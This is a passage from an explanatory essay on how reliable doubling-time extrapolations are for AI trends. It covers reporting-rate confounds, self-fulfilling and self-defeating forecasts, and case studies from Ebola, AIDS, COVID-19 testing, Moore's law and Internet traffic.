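# How reliable are doubling-time forecasts of AI capability, deployment and incidents?

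## How a doubling time is calculated, and what can change it

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if its present growth rate holds. Demographers calculate it for populations, physicians for tumours and epidemiologists for outbreaks, and in recent years people have begun to use it for artificial intelligence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes doubling times for the length of the tasks that models can complete. Doubling times can also be calculated for users, revenue and the number of harmful incidents in public databases. They are appealing because a single number summarises past growth and, if the growth rate holds, can be used to project future growth. Such a forecast is an extrapolation, which continues a past trend beyond the data.

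The growth rate may also change. Developers, users, and the people who report incidents or test AI systems all watch these trends, and their responses can speed a trend up, slow it down, or merely change how it looks in the records. Extrapolation still has some value, but a forecaster has to know what went into the number before trusting it to keep doubling.

### From a list of counts to a doubling time

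A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The formula is

y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/T),

where y0 is the starting value, t the time since the start and T the doubling time. When t equals T the quantity has doubled once, when t equals 2T it has doubled twice, and so on. Scientists often write the same curve as y0 · e^(λt), with a continuous growth rate λ. *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt*, a paper on Italian COVID-19 data, gives both forms and the link between them: T is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by λ. A quantity that grows 10% a month therefore doubles in a little over seven months.

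To get T from real data, take logarithms. In base 2 the formula becomes

log2 y(t) = log2 y0 + t/T,

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per unit of time. So the analyst plots the logarithm of each count against its date, draws the line that makes the squared vertical gaps between line and points as small as possible, and turns the slope upside down. Suppose a series reads 100, then 190 six months later, then 400 after a year. The base-2 logarithms are about 6.64, 7.57 and 8.64, the best line rises by 2 over 12 months, and the doubling time is 6 months.

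Calculating a doubling time is quick, but choosing the data takes longer and affects the result. *State-level variation of initial COVID-19 dynamics in the United States* starts each state's series at 25 cases, because fits that began lower were inconsistent, probably owing to early differences in reporting and case definitions. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* discards everything below 100 confirmed cases or 10 deaths and then uses two weeks of data. With a shorter window, a few unusual transmission events could dominate the slope, while a longer one would include the period after restrictions had ended the exponential phase. Every doubling time depends on a window like these, and a good straight-line fit is evidence only about growth within that window.

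Small errors in T also compound, because T is in the exponent. Suppose one forecaster thinks something doubles every 4 months and another thinks it doubles every 7. The first expects growth by a factor of 8 after one year, 2^(24/4) = 64 after two and 512 after three. The second expects about 3.3 after one year, 2^(24/7) ≈ 11 after two and 35 after three. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles about every nine months. Even a half-month difference, 4 months against 4.5, leads to forecasts of 64-fold and about 40-fold growth over two years. An extrapolation therefore needs a prediction interval, a range within which the future value should fall with a stated probability, and that range has to widen quickly as the forecast extends further ahead.

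### What a count is made of

So far the data have been simple counts. But nobody counts AI incidents directly. What a database holds is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × reporting rate.

Exposure is the amount of use or testing during which an event could occur, such as users, hours or runs of an AI agent. The reporting rate is the share of events that end up in the record. The equation is true by definition, but it is a useful reminder to check which of the three factors grew when a count rises.

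Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and so the growth rates add. In doublings per month,

1/T(reports) = 1/T(exposure) + 1/T(events per use) + 1/T(reporting rate).

A factor that stays constant does not affect the doubling time. If a database always catches one event in fifty, its doubling time is right even though its totals are far too low. This also means that the growth of a count doesn't show how much the count misses. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* makes this point against a method for estimating hidden cases from reported ones. When true infections grow by a steady factor and a fixed share of them is recorded, that share cancels out of the method's formula. The method then gives nearly the same upper bound on the share recorded, typically about 45 to 50%, whatever the true share is.

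A doubling time based on incident reports can mislead when the reporting rate changes. In an invented example, reports of some kind of AI incident rise from 100 to 400 in a year, a doubling time of 6 months. Over the same year, use of the systems grows 1.5-fold, and the reporting rate doubles because journalists and companies pay more attention. Use and reporting together account for a factor of 3 in the fourfold rise, so events per use grow only about 1.33-fold.

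| | Growth over the year | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4-fold | 2.00 | 6 months |
| Use | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | about 21 months |
| Reporting rate | 2-fold | 1.00 | 12 months |
| Events per use | 1.33-fold | 0.42 | about 29 months |

The right doubling time depends on what one wants to know. The danger per use doubles in about 29 months, and this is the figure to use for the safety of a given use. Actual events, which are use multiplied by events per use, still doubled in the year, so the figure for total harm is 12 months. The 6-month doubling measures the workload of whoever maintains the database, and it greatly overstates how fast the systems are getting more dangerous.

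The result in the example is also sensitive to the assumed reporting rate, as it is in real cases. If the reporting rate had tripled instead of doubling, events per use would have fallen by about 11%. An analyst rarely knows the reporting rate that precisely, because that requires an independent estimate of the events nobody reported. The reporting rate also cannot exceed 100%, so if it went from 30% to 60% in the year of the example, it has less than one doubling left. Once it stops rising, reports will double every 12 months instead of every 6, even if the trends in use and in the systems stay the same.

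Events per use is an average over all kinds of use. If people move from asking a model for recipes to letting it run their e-mail, the average may rise even if no system has become worse at either task.

### Who can bend the trend

The people around an AI trend can respond to it in four ways, and the cases in later sections test each of them.

Developers can put more money and staff into a capability that is showing good results, fix the fault behind a series of incidents, or withhold a model. These choices change the systems' actual capabilities or the actual rate of harm per use.

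Users can change exposure, events per use or both by taking up a tool, dropping it or supervising it more closely. Epidemics show how quickly such changes in behaviour can affect a doubling time. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports initial doubling times of between 2 and 3.5 days in the worst-hit European countries in early 2020. These lengthened as physical distancing reduced contact between people, even though the virus still had many people left to infect.

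Reporters, including journalists, database editors and companies with a duty to disclose, can change what they record. At least at first, this changes only the reporting rate.

A change in testing can alter a measured doubling time even when the underlying trend stays the same. A new test may expose failures that were always there, while an old test on which models already score near the maximum may show no progress even though their ability is still rising. The same problem occurs in epidemiology, where *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* warns that changes in testing policy can distort the standard estimates of doubling time and growth rate.

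Measuring incidents can affect how many occur. A laboratory that runs ten times as many trials of an agent may see more incidents because the extra trials give the agent more opportunities to cause them. Reports and test results also usually reach a developer who then fixes something, so a change in measurement this year can change the number of incidents next year.

One way to tell the two apart is to compare records that depend on different people. For Italy, *Challenges in control of COVID-19* compared confirmed cases with hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths, and all four gave initial doubling times in the same range. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* also found fairly consistent figures for cases and deaths. A surge in testing would raise the case count much more than the number of deaths, so agreement between them makes it less likely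 that testing produced the trend. A common bias could still affect several records at once, so agreement is not proof, but it is much better evidence than a single series.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People can respond to a forecast of a trend as well as to the trend itself, and the forecast then becomes one of the causes of what happens. Such a forecast is reflexive. It is self-defeating if people's reaction makes it false and self-fulfilling if their reaction makes it true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the standard example of a self-defeating forecast, from the philosopher Roger Buck: an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, growers believe him and plant something else, and the glut never comes. In a bank run, the forecast is self-fulfilling because depositors who hear that the bank will fail take out their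 money, which makes it fail.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasting was doomed because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recounts his argument. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction seems not to help, because people will react to the adjusted forecast too, and to any further adjustment.

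Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him with a short mathematical argument, which Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out clearly in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and p the outcome, which depends on the forecast through some reaction function, p = R(P). A correct public forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*, meaning that it comes true even after everyone has reacted to it. Such a value exists if R is continuous (a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different outcome) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits). Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion for election polls, also in 1954.

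For a single quantity, the proof can be sketched on a graph. If the outcome must lie between 0 and 800, we can plot it against the forecast and add the diagonal where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be below the diagonal, and at 800 it can't be above. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is right.

The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster can reach it by repeated revision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 incidents would occur next year if developers took no extra care, and that each incident in the published forecast prompts enough care to prevent half an incident. A forecast of 800 then leads to 400 incidents, and a forecast of 400 leads to 600. The correct forecast is about 533, and a forecaster who started at 800 and kept revising to match the result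 would approach it through 400, 600, 500 and 550. If each forecast incident instead prevents one and a half, the correct forecast is 320, but the same method swings between 800 and 0 forever, because a forecast of 800 leads to no incidents and a forecast of 0 leads to 800. Buck took the theorem to mean that the forecaster catches up by repeated adjustment, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called an "admittedly tempting mistake".

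These conditions can fail. Suppose a regulator will stop all new releases if the forecast reaches 500, and that 200 incidents occur with the stop and 800 without it. Any forecast below 500 is then too low and any forecast of 500 or more is too high, so no correct forecast exists. Real reactions often have thresholds of this kind. Even where P* exists, the forecaster has to know R to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never learn R. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Harel also concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. The 1954 result therefore shows only that reaction alone does not make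 a public forecast wrong.

Another worry is that the relationships a forecast is built on may change. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) makes this argument about the large statistical models of the economy that governments used to compare policies. Such a model predicts the effects of a new policy using equations estimated from past data. But the coefficients in those equations summarise choices people made based on their expectations, which were shaped by the policy then in force, so changing the policy changes the coefficients.

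Lucas's example of an investment tax credit illustrates the size of the error. The best forecasts of the day treated the credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment now, so a temporary credit should have a much larger immediate effect than a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the usual method gave, though he expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if delays were modeled more realistically.

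Lucas also conceded that economic models forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. If the underlying relationships drift slowly, this practice produces good short-term forecasts even when the model is unreliable over the long term, where the drift accumulates. A doubling time that an analyst re-estimates every few months may likewise be nearly right for each coming quarter and still be no guide to the next three years. Lucas's argument implies that a good fit to past data gives no assurance that an AI series will keep the same growth rate when companies or governments change course, although the rate need not change.

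Computer scientists later studied the same problem in machine learning. A bank that uses a model to predict who will default also affects who defaults, because the prediction sets the interest rate. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and co-authors named this subject performative prediction and gave it a formal framework. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source, but in their framework the data depend on the model in use. They call a predictor "performatively stable" if no alternative does better on the data that result from using it. Such a predictor closely resembles P*. They also worked out when repeated retraining reaches such a point and when it does not, much as the revising forecaster above settles in one case and swings in the other.

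Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a correct forecast exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to use data to efficiently find forecasts that are correct on average, even when outcomes jump at a threshold. The method makes the forecast partly random. In the regulator example, a forecaster who tosses a coin between publishing 499 and 500 will see 800 incidents half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 500. The forecasts match the outcomes on average, but each one misses by about 300. Perdomo's method can meet far stricter tests than this, but he also proved that forecasts that pass them may still be of little use. For example, suppose investors follow the forecast so closely that a product's chance of success always equals the published probability. A forecast of 50% would be accurate as a probability but uninformative.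 A forecast of 100% would also be accurate, and it would make every product succeed.

Accuracy may be the wrong standard for a reflexive forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the aim of being accurate from the aim of influencing the outcome. It gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. Similarly, if a warning that incidents will double leads developers to prevent the doubling, the warning has served its purpose, even though it will count as a failed forecast.

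This makes the record of past forecasts hard to interpret, because not every failed forecast was a useful warning. Buck counted a forecast as reflexive only if people believed it and acted on it, and if it would have turned out differently had it stayed private. These conditions are hard to establish afterwards. The trend might have slowed anyway, or people may have reacted to it without having heard of any forecast. In an epidemic, for example, some people may stay at home because the hospitals are already full, and others because a model predicts they will be full next month. Both reactions lengthen the doubling time, so the curve can't be used to tell them apart.

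## Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the best-known case in which forecasters assumed a doubling time would hold and missed by a wide margin. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

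### How CDC reached 1.4 million

In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues started from the roughly 2,700 cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported by late August. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The team fitted a spreadsheet model to the reported cases, then ran it forward assuming that neither the response nor people's behaviour would change. The projection rises from 8,000 cases on 30 September to 550,000 on 20 January, about six doublings in 112 days, or one every 18 days.

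The larger figure includes a correction based on hospital beds. The model estimated that Ebola patients in Liberia would occupy 143 beds on 28 August, but experts put the real number at about 320, or 2.2 times as many. The team chose a correction factor of 2.5 for both Liberia and Sierra Leone, and warned that the true factor might differ between regions and change over time. By January, CDC had lowered the correction factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, based on the judgement of health officials in the field.

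The 1.4 million is therefore an estimate of all cases, reported or not, so the final count of reported cases is better compared with the 550,000. Even if only half of all cases were recorded, the true total was below 60,000, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

The overestimate was also confined to Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projections with the cases reported up to 27 December. CDC had projected about 226,000 cases for Liberia, 28 times the 8,012 reported. For Sierra Leone it had projected about 7,600, fewer than the 9,409 reported, even though the projection assumed that no further help would come.

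The method did well over short periods. About two weeks after the last data, the model's projection was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. Liberian cases took more than two weeks to double, so this was less than one doubling ahead, while the projection for 20 January was seven or eight doublings ahead. Meltzer and colleagues suggested it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but the January projection went almost five months beyond the data.

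### Why Liberia's cases stopped doubling

In the CDC model, isolating just under half of patients, either in hospital or at home with precautions that included a safe burial, was enough to make cases fall. A patient infected 0.12 other people on average in hospital, 0.18 at home with precautions and 1.8 at home without them. By the model's assumptions, about 10% of Liberian patients in August were in hospital and 8% were at home with precautions, which gives an average of 1.5 new infections per patient. Cases fall when this average, the reproduction number, drops below 1. With 70% of patients isolated, the target CDC recommended, it would be about 0.65 if most of those patients were at home with precautions. *Understanding Ebola*, a later review, cites United Nations estimates of the reproduction number for the whole epidemic of about 1.4 in September and below 1 in December.

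The timing suggests that the international response did not start the decline in Liberia's cases. In the data used by *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, Liberia's confirmed cases peaked at 364 in the first week of September. CDC's broader count, which includes suspected cases, peaked at about 600 a week in the middle of the month. The United States and international organisations had only recently promised more beds when the projection came out on 23 September. The promised treatment units and the publicity around the 1.4 million figure came too late to have started the decline, although both may have sped it up. A shortage of laboratory capacity could have flattened the September count, but it would not explain why weekly cases then fell to between 100 and 150 by the end of December.

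The remaining explanations are measures already under way in Liberia and changes in how people cared for the sick and buried the dead. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) credits treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. These came within a few months of each other and affected the same people, so we can't tell from the national curve how much each contributed.

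Another possibility is that Ebola was never growing exponentially for long. The epidemiologist Gerardo Chowell and colleagues have used a "generalized-growth model" to describe such epidemics, and *Is it growing exponentially fast?* sets it out:

C′(t) = r · C(t)^p.

Here C is the cumulative number of cases, C′ the number of new cases per unit of time, r a growth parameter and p a number between 0 and 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 0, the same number of new cases appears every day. For values in between, the solution is

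C(t) = (r(1−p)t + C(0)^(1−p))^(1/(1−p)),

and it follows that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, a difference that is hard to see in a few weeks of noisy data.

Slight early curvature makes a large difference over several months. Suppose an epidemic starts with 2,700 cases and its first doubling takes 20 days. After 145 days, the time from CDC's last data to 20 January, exponential growth gives about 410,000 cases. With p = 0.8 the total is about 105,000, and with p = 0.5 it is about 43,000. These values of p are illustrations rather than estimates for Liberia, but they show that such curvature could account for much of the error.

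Ebola cases should grow more slowly than exponentially (p below 1) because the virus spreads through close contact and people's contacts are limited, as *A MATLAB toolbox to fit and forecast growth trajectories* explains. A patient's relatives are often also the relatives of whoever infected the patient, so the virus runs out of new people to infect nearby while most of the country is still uninfected. Sierra Leone's growth had slowed even before CDC made its projection. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* puts the growth rate at 8.5% a day in the early phase and 2.1% later, so the doubling time rose from about 8 days to 33. The fast early phase may have reflected clusters of infections in hospitals.

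But p only describes the shape of a curve, and growing caution lowers it just as a shortage of new contacts does. In this model, the number of new cases per day never falls, whatever the value of p. Slower-than-exponential growth can therefore explain why Liberia would not have reached hundreds of thousands of cases by the forecast date, but it can't explain the decline in new cases after September, which required a drop in transmission.

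### Was it a failed forecast?

CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases assumed that nothing more was done and nobody changed their behaviour. CDC added in the report that such figures would become "very unlikely" once the promised measures were in place. Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* reported that CDC's director, Tom Frieden, told journalists at the launch that a surge in effort "now can break the back of the epidemic". In the model, each 30-day delay in isolating patients roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases. On this view, the projection was a warning of the self-defeating kind described earlier, and its failure to come true doesn't count against it.

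This defence is right about what CDC claimed, but it also means that nobody can score the 550,000 projection, because its condition was never met. Behaviour was never very likely to stay the same, since people who see their neighbours dying of Ebola will probably become more careful about touching the sick, with or without foreign help. The projection is useful for showing what is at stake, but a planner deciding how many beds to build also needs a forecast that includes the likely reaction.

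CDC overestimated again in January 2015, though by less. It projected about 15,700 cases in Sierra Leone by 20 March, assuming, as before, no further change. At the rate laboratories were then confirming cases, about 13,000 of these would have been confirmed. By July, Sierra Leone had 9,896 confirmed cases. CDC's projection for Guinea was also too high.

### AIDS and the opposite mistake

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that growth will slow. In 1840 the British statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically, in a roughly bell-shaped curve. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, of the University of Southern California, applied this idea to AIDS in the United States. Their data covered 1982 to 1987, and cases had risen every year.

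In a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor, which Bregman and Langmuir put at 0.8647. They projected 21,978 cases for 1988, 1.137 times the 19,333 of 1987. Multiplying that ratio by 0.8647 gives 0.983 for 1989, or 21,604 cases, and multiplying again gives 0.850 for 1990, or 18,363 cases. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) lists these figures and the end of the series, 921 cases in 1995, by which time the total would have reached 200,000.

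CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995) puts the actual total at 501,310 by October of that year. Part of the gap arose because CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1987 and again in 1993. According to *Impact of the expanded AIDS surveillance case definition* (1994), the 1993 change raised reported cases by 111% in a single year, while cases under the old definition fell slightly. Anyone who had calculated a doubling time from those two years would have concluded that the epidemic was doubling in less than a year, when it had stopped growing.

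The projection also fails for the years before 1993, which are a fairer test. Health departments reported 49,016 cases in 1992, while the bell curve gives about 8,600. By the end of that year the total was already above 250,000. Diagnoses did peak in 1992, at 75,457 by the later count in *HIV surveillance* (2011). But they fell substantially only after effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, and then levelled off at about 38,000 a year.

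Better evidence than the curve was available at the time. AIDS usually appears years after infection with HIV, so many of the patients of the 1990s already carried the virus when Bregman and Langmuir wrote. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, recounts that critics immediately pointed to a survey from the late 1980s in which the estimated number of people infected with HIV was five times the number of AIDS cases the curve allowed for. The medical journal published the projection with two critical editorials, and Nishiura thinks the projection had little effect on American health policy as a result.

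Nishiura also describes a Japanese forecast that erred in the other direction, predicting far more AIDS cases than later occurred. About one in five Japanese AIDS patients had received an HIV diagnosis before they fell ill, so researchers assumed that about one in five HIV infections had been reported. They multiplied the reported infections by 5.1 and assumed a steady rise. The share of AIDS patients with an earlier diagnosis was a poor guide to how many infections testing had missed, because people with AIDS are not a random sample of people with HIV.

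### When the number of tests changes

COVID-19 made this problem much more visible because testing capacity changed every week. *Changes in testing rates could mask the novel coronavirus disease* (Omori, Mizumoto and Chowell, 2020) describes how, once new infections exceed the available tests, the daily number of positive results stays about the same and the cumulative count rises in a straight line, even if infections are still doubling. When capacity then expands, the count catches up and seems to grow faster than the epidemic.

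Omori and colleagues suspected the first of these effects in Japan, where confirmed cases grew linearly until 5 March 2020 while Italy's grew exponentially. Japan had sharply increased its testing on 4 March, and its numbers of hospitalised and severe cases showed signs of exponential growth. The researchers acknowledge that containment measures or a series of isolated clusters could also have produced linear growth, so the effect is likely in Japan but not proven.

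The obvious correction is to divide positive results by tests. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* does this with growth rates, subtracting the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of positives. Suppose that over four weeks positives rise from 100 to 400 a week while tests rise from 1,000 to 8,000. Positives have doubled twice, a doubling time of two weeks, but tests have doubled three times. The corrected figure is minus one doubling, which means the share of tests that are positive has halved, from 10% to 5%.

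The correction assumes that the extra people tested were as likely to be infected as the first thousand, so it does not show that infections have halved. In early 2020, laboratories often reserved scarce tests for people who were seriously ill or had clear symptoms, and tested others later. The table shows two ways to reach the same totals.

| | First week | Fifth week, epidemic growing | Fifth week, epidemic shrinking |
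|---|---|---|---|
| People with clear symptoms | 100 of 1,000 positive (10%) | 200 of 1,000 positive (20%) | 80 of 1,000 positive (8%) |
| Everyone else | no tests | 200 of 7,000 positive (2.9%) | 320 of 7,000 positive (4.6%) |
| All tests | 100 of 1,000 positive (10%) | 400 of 8,000 positive (5%) | 400 of 8,000 positive (5%) |

In the middle column, infection among comparable patients has doubled while the overall share has halved. Only a breakdown by reason for testing can distinguish the two situations, and public totals often don't include one.

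*Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* found that cases grew less than proportionally with tests from week to week and across US states, but proportionally or even faster from month to month in the average country. If tests rise eightfold and positives fourfold, the estimated change in infections depends on this relationship. If each doubling of tests adds half a doubling of positives, the extra testing explains 1.5 of the 2 doublings in positives, and infections have risen by about 41%. If it adds a full doubling, infections have halved. Statistical estimates of how cases respond to testing are doubtful because governments also test more when an epidemic is growing.

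The share of positive tests is more informative when it moves in the same direction as the number of tests. In New York in early March 2020, according to *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak*, both were rising, and extra testing of healthier people could not have caused that. In the Australian state of Victoria, by contrast, daily tests dropped by about a third between 10 July and 10 August 2020, and *The introduction of a mandatory mask policy* found that the positive share grew faster than the case count. The change in growth after the state required masks was similar on both measures, so that finding did not depend on correcting for testing.

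### Records that depend less on testing

Analysts also turned to hospital admissions and deaths. These depend less on how many people with mild symptoms get tested, but each has its own bias. Admissions stop rising when beds run out, and they change when doctors alter the criteria for admission or the virus moves into a younger population. In Japan, the hospital figures also soon went from exponential to linear growth, and Omori and colleagues mention limited beds and varying delays before admission as possible reasons.

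Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they come weeks later, so a doubling time based on deaths describes the epidemic of the previous month. Better treatment also lowers deaths even if infections stay the same. Deaths are still a useful check on case counts. *Patterns of the COVID-19 pandemic spread around the world* reports that after an exponential start, case counts in different countries followed a power law, the slower growth that the generalised growth model gives when p is below 1. Deaths led to the same conclusion. Expanded testing was unlikely to have produced the pattern, because it would have made growth look more exponential.

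Testing a random sample of the population avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to come forward for testing, if most of the people invited take part. But a sample may include too few infected people to measure growth reliably. If 0.5% of people are infected, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them, and an increase to ten could easily be chance. Researchers can learn more from the same tests by measuring the amount of virus, since recently infected people tend to carry more of it and make up a larger share of infections when an epidemic is growing. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* tested this approach in simulations in which the amount of testing changed.

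### Forecasts of the next four weeks

The COVID-19 pandemic also produced a rare, large public record of forecasts submitted before the outcome was known. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, working with CDC, began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and added forecasts of cases for every state and county in July (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). The Hub combined the submissions into a single "ensemble" forecast with prediction intervals.

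At turning points, the outcome fell outside the 95% intervals much more than 5% of the time. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which compares influenza forecasts with the Hub's record, notes that the COVID-19 forecasts were systematically too low while numbers were rising and too high while they were falling. Accuracy and coverage both declined when numbers changed rapidly. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the Australian ensemble also tended to miss the start of a wave and then overshoot its peak, although in the examples shown the peaks still fell within its wide intervals.

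Forecasts of cases were worse than forecasts of deaths. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluated an ensemble of specialist teams' forecasts under scoring rules that the study's organisers had fixed in advance. For cases, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow from two weeks ahead, and at three and four weeks it did no better than a baseline that assumed zero growth by repeating the last observed value. For deaths, it clearly beat the baseline and its intervals were satisfactory. Similar case results in the United States led the Hub to suspend its longer-range ensemble forecasts of cases for a time.

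The likely reason is that most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, and many are already in the case count, so forecasters can use current cases to predict deaths. To predict cases, they have to guess how many people will be infected in the coming weeks, which depends on rules that governments have not yet announced and on how the public will respond to them.

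## Moore's law, Internet traffic and solar power

Most people who react to an epidemic want it to stop growing, but technology companies usually want growth to continue, and many invest on the assumption that it will. Their investment can sustain a trend for decades, as it did with computer chips. It can also leave them with equipment nobody needs, as it did with the Internet in the late 1990s. Official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to slow and underestimated it for years.

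### Moore's law as a shared target

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years, and the revised version of "Moore's law" did remarkably well. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* lists 2,300 transistors on an Intel chip from 1971 and over 5 billion on another launched in 2014, which is about 21 doublings in 43 years. Yearly doubling from 1971 would have overestimated the 2014 chip's transistor count by a factor of about four million.

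Moore's law lasted partly because the industry adopted it as a target. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes it as a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that companies worked to sustain because they risked falling behind competitors if they didn't. No company could keep the pace alone, because each new generation of chips needs new materials and machines from many suppliers. Those suppliers need to be ready at about the same time, since one that is two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. In 1993 members of the US Semiconductor Industry Association drew up the first of a series of technology roadmaps, which let them plan these steps together. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* describes chip innovation as coordinated and synchronised across different engineering fields.

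In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the two-year doubling of Moore's law was a public forecast that stayed correct after everyone had reacted to it. It stayed correct only while companies could meet the roadmap's targets, and they were lucky that shrinking a transistor also made it work better.

### What it cost to keep the pace

The pace also held because companies put more and more research into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the calculation, which starts from an identity:

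growth rate of chip density = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats growth in transistor density as a constant 35% a year, which is a two-year doubling expressed as a continuous rate. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because density grew no faster, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year.

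The figure of 18 depends on whose research counts. Chip companies also work on other things, and semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold increase when they weight every firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold increase with one of their broader counts. The increase would also be overstated if they had missed early firms that later disappeared, a risk they acknowledge and tried to limit by including companies such as Fairchild. Because researchers may duplicate each other's work, twice as many of them may produce less than twice as many ideas. If ideas rise with the three-quarter power of the number of researchers, productivity fell about 9-fold, and it still declines under the other corrections.

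Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection, that nobody should expect a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes about 25 times as many researchers. This is a good objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, remarking that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the question that matters to a forecaster, because people were extrapolating a constant doubling time.

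Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research expanded so fast. Had companies spent less, they would have made slower progress but also used up the easier ideas more slowly. We therefore can't assume that physics dictated the 18-fold increase in research that accompanied the doubling.

### How Moore's law slowed

Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in 2015 that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two. According to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2018), Intel said the slowdown began with its chips of about 2012. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had delayed its next generation of chips from 2016 to late 2017 and decided to leave more time between later generations. Over ten years, doubling every two and a half years gives 16-fold growth, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two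 years.

Moore's law slowed partly because of heat, which becomes harder to remove as more circuitry goes into the same space. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) relayed a report in *Nature* that the industry's next roadmap would acknowledge that the law was nearing its end. The roadmap's sponsors were also about to abandon it, so the industry lost the shared timetable that had supported the trend at about the time the trend itself was ending.

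People had long predicted the end of Moore's law, often about a decade ahead, and most of them were too early. The industry's own engineers did better, and they expected a slowdown because they could see which techniques were nearing their limits. An edition of their roadmap that looked ahead to 2016 warned that most known techniques would approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years, and the 2010 edition forecast that growth would slow around 2013.

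### Internet traffic and the hundred-day claim

In the late 1990s the prevailing view was that Internet traffic doubled every three or four months. The best-known version of the claim gave a doubling time of 100 days, or growth of about 12.6-fold a year. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the company Inktomi. The paper attributed the estimate to Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, a large network operator owned by WorldCom. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated it twice, once as fact and once as UUNET's estimate. The Federal Communications Commission also repeated it. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies.

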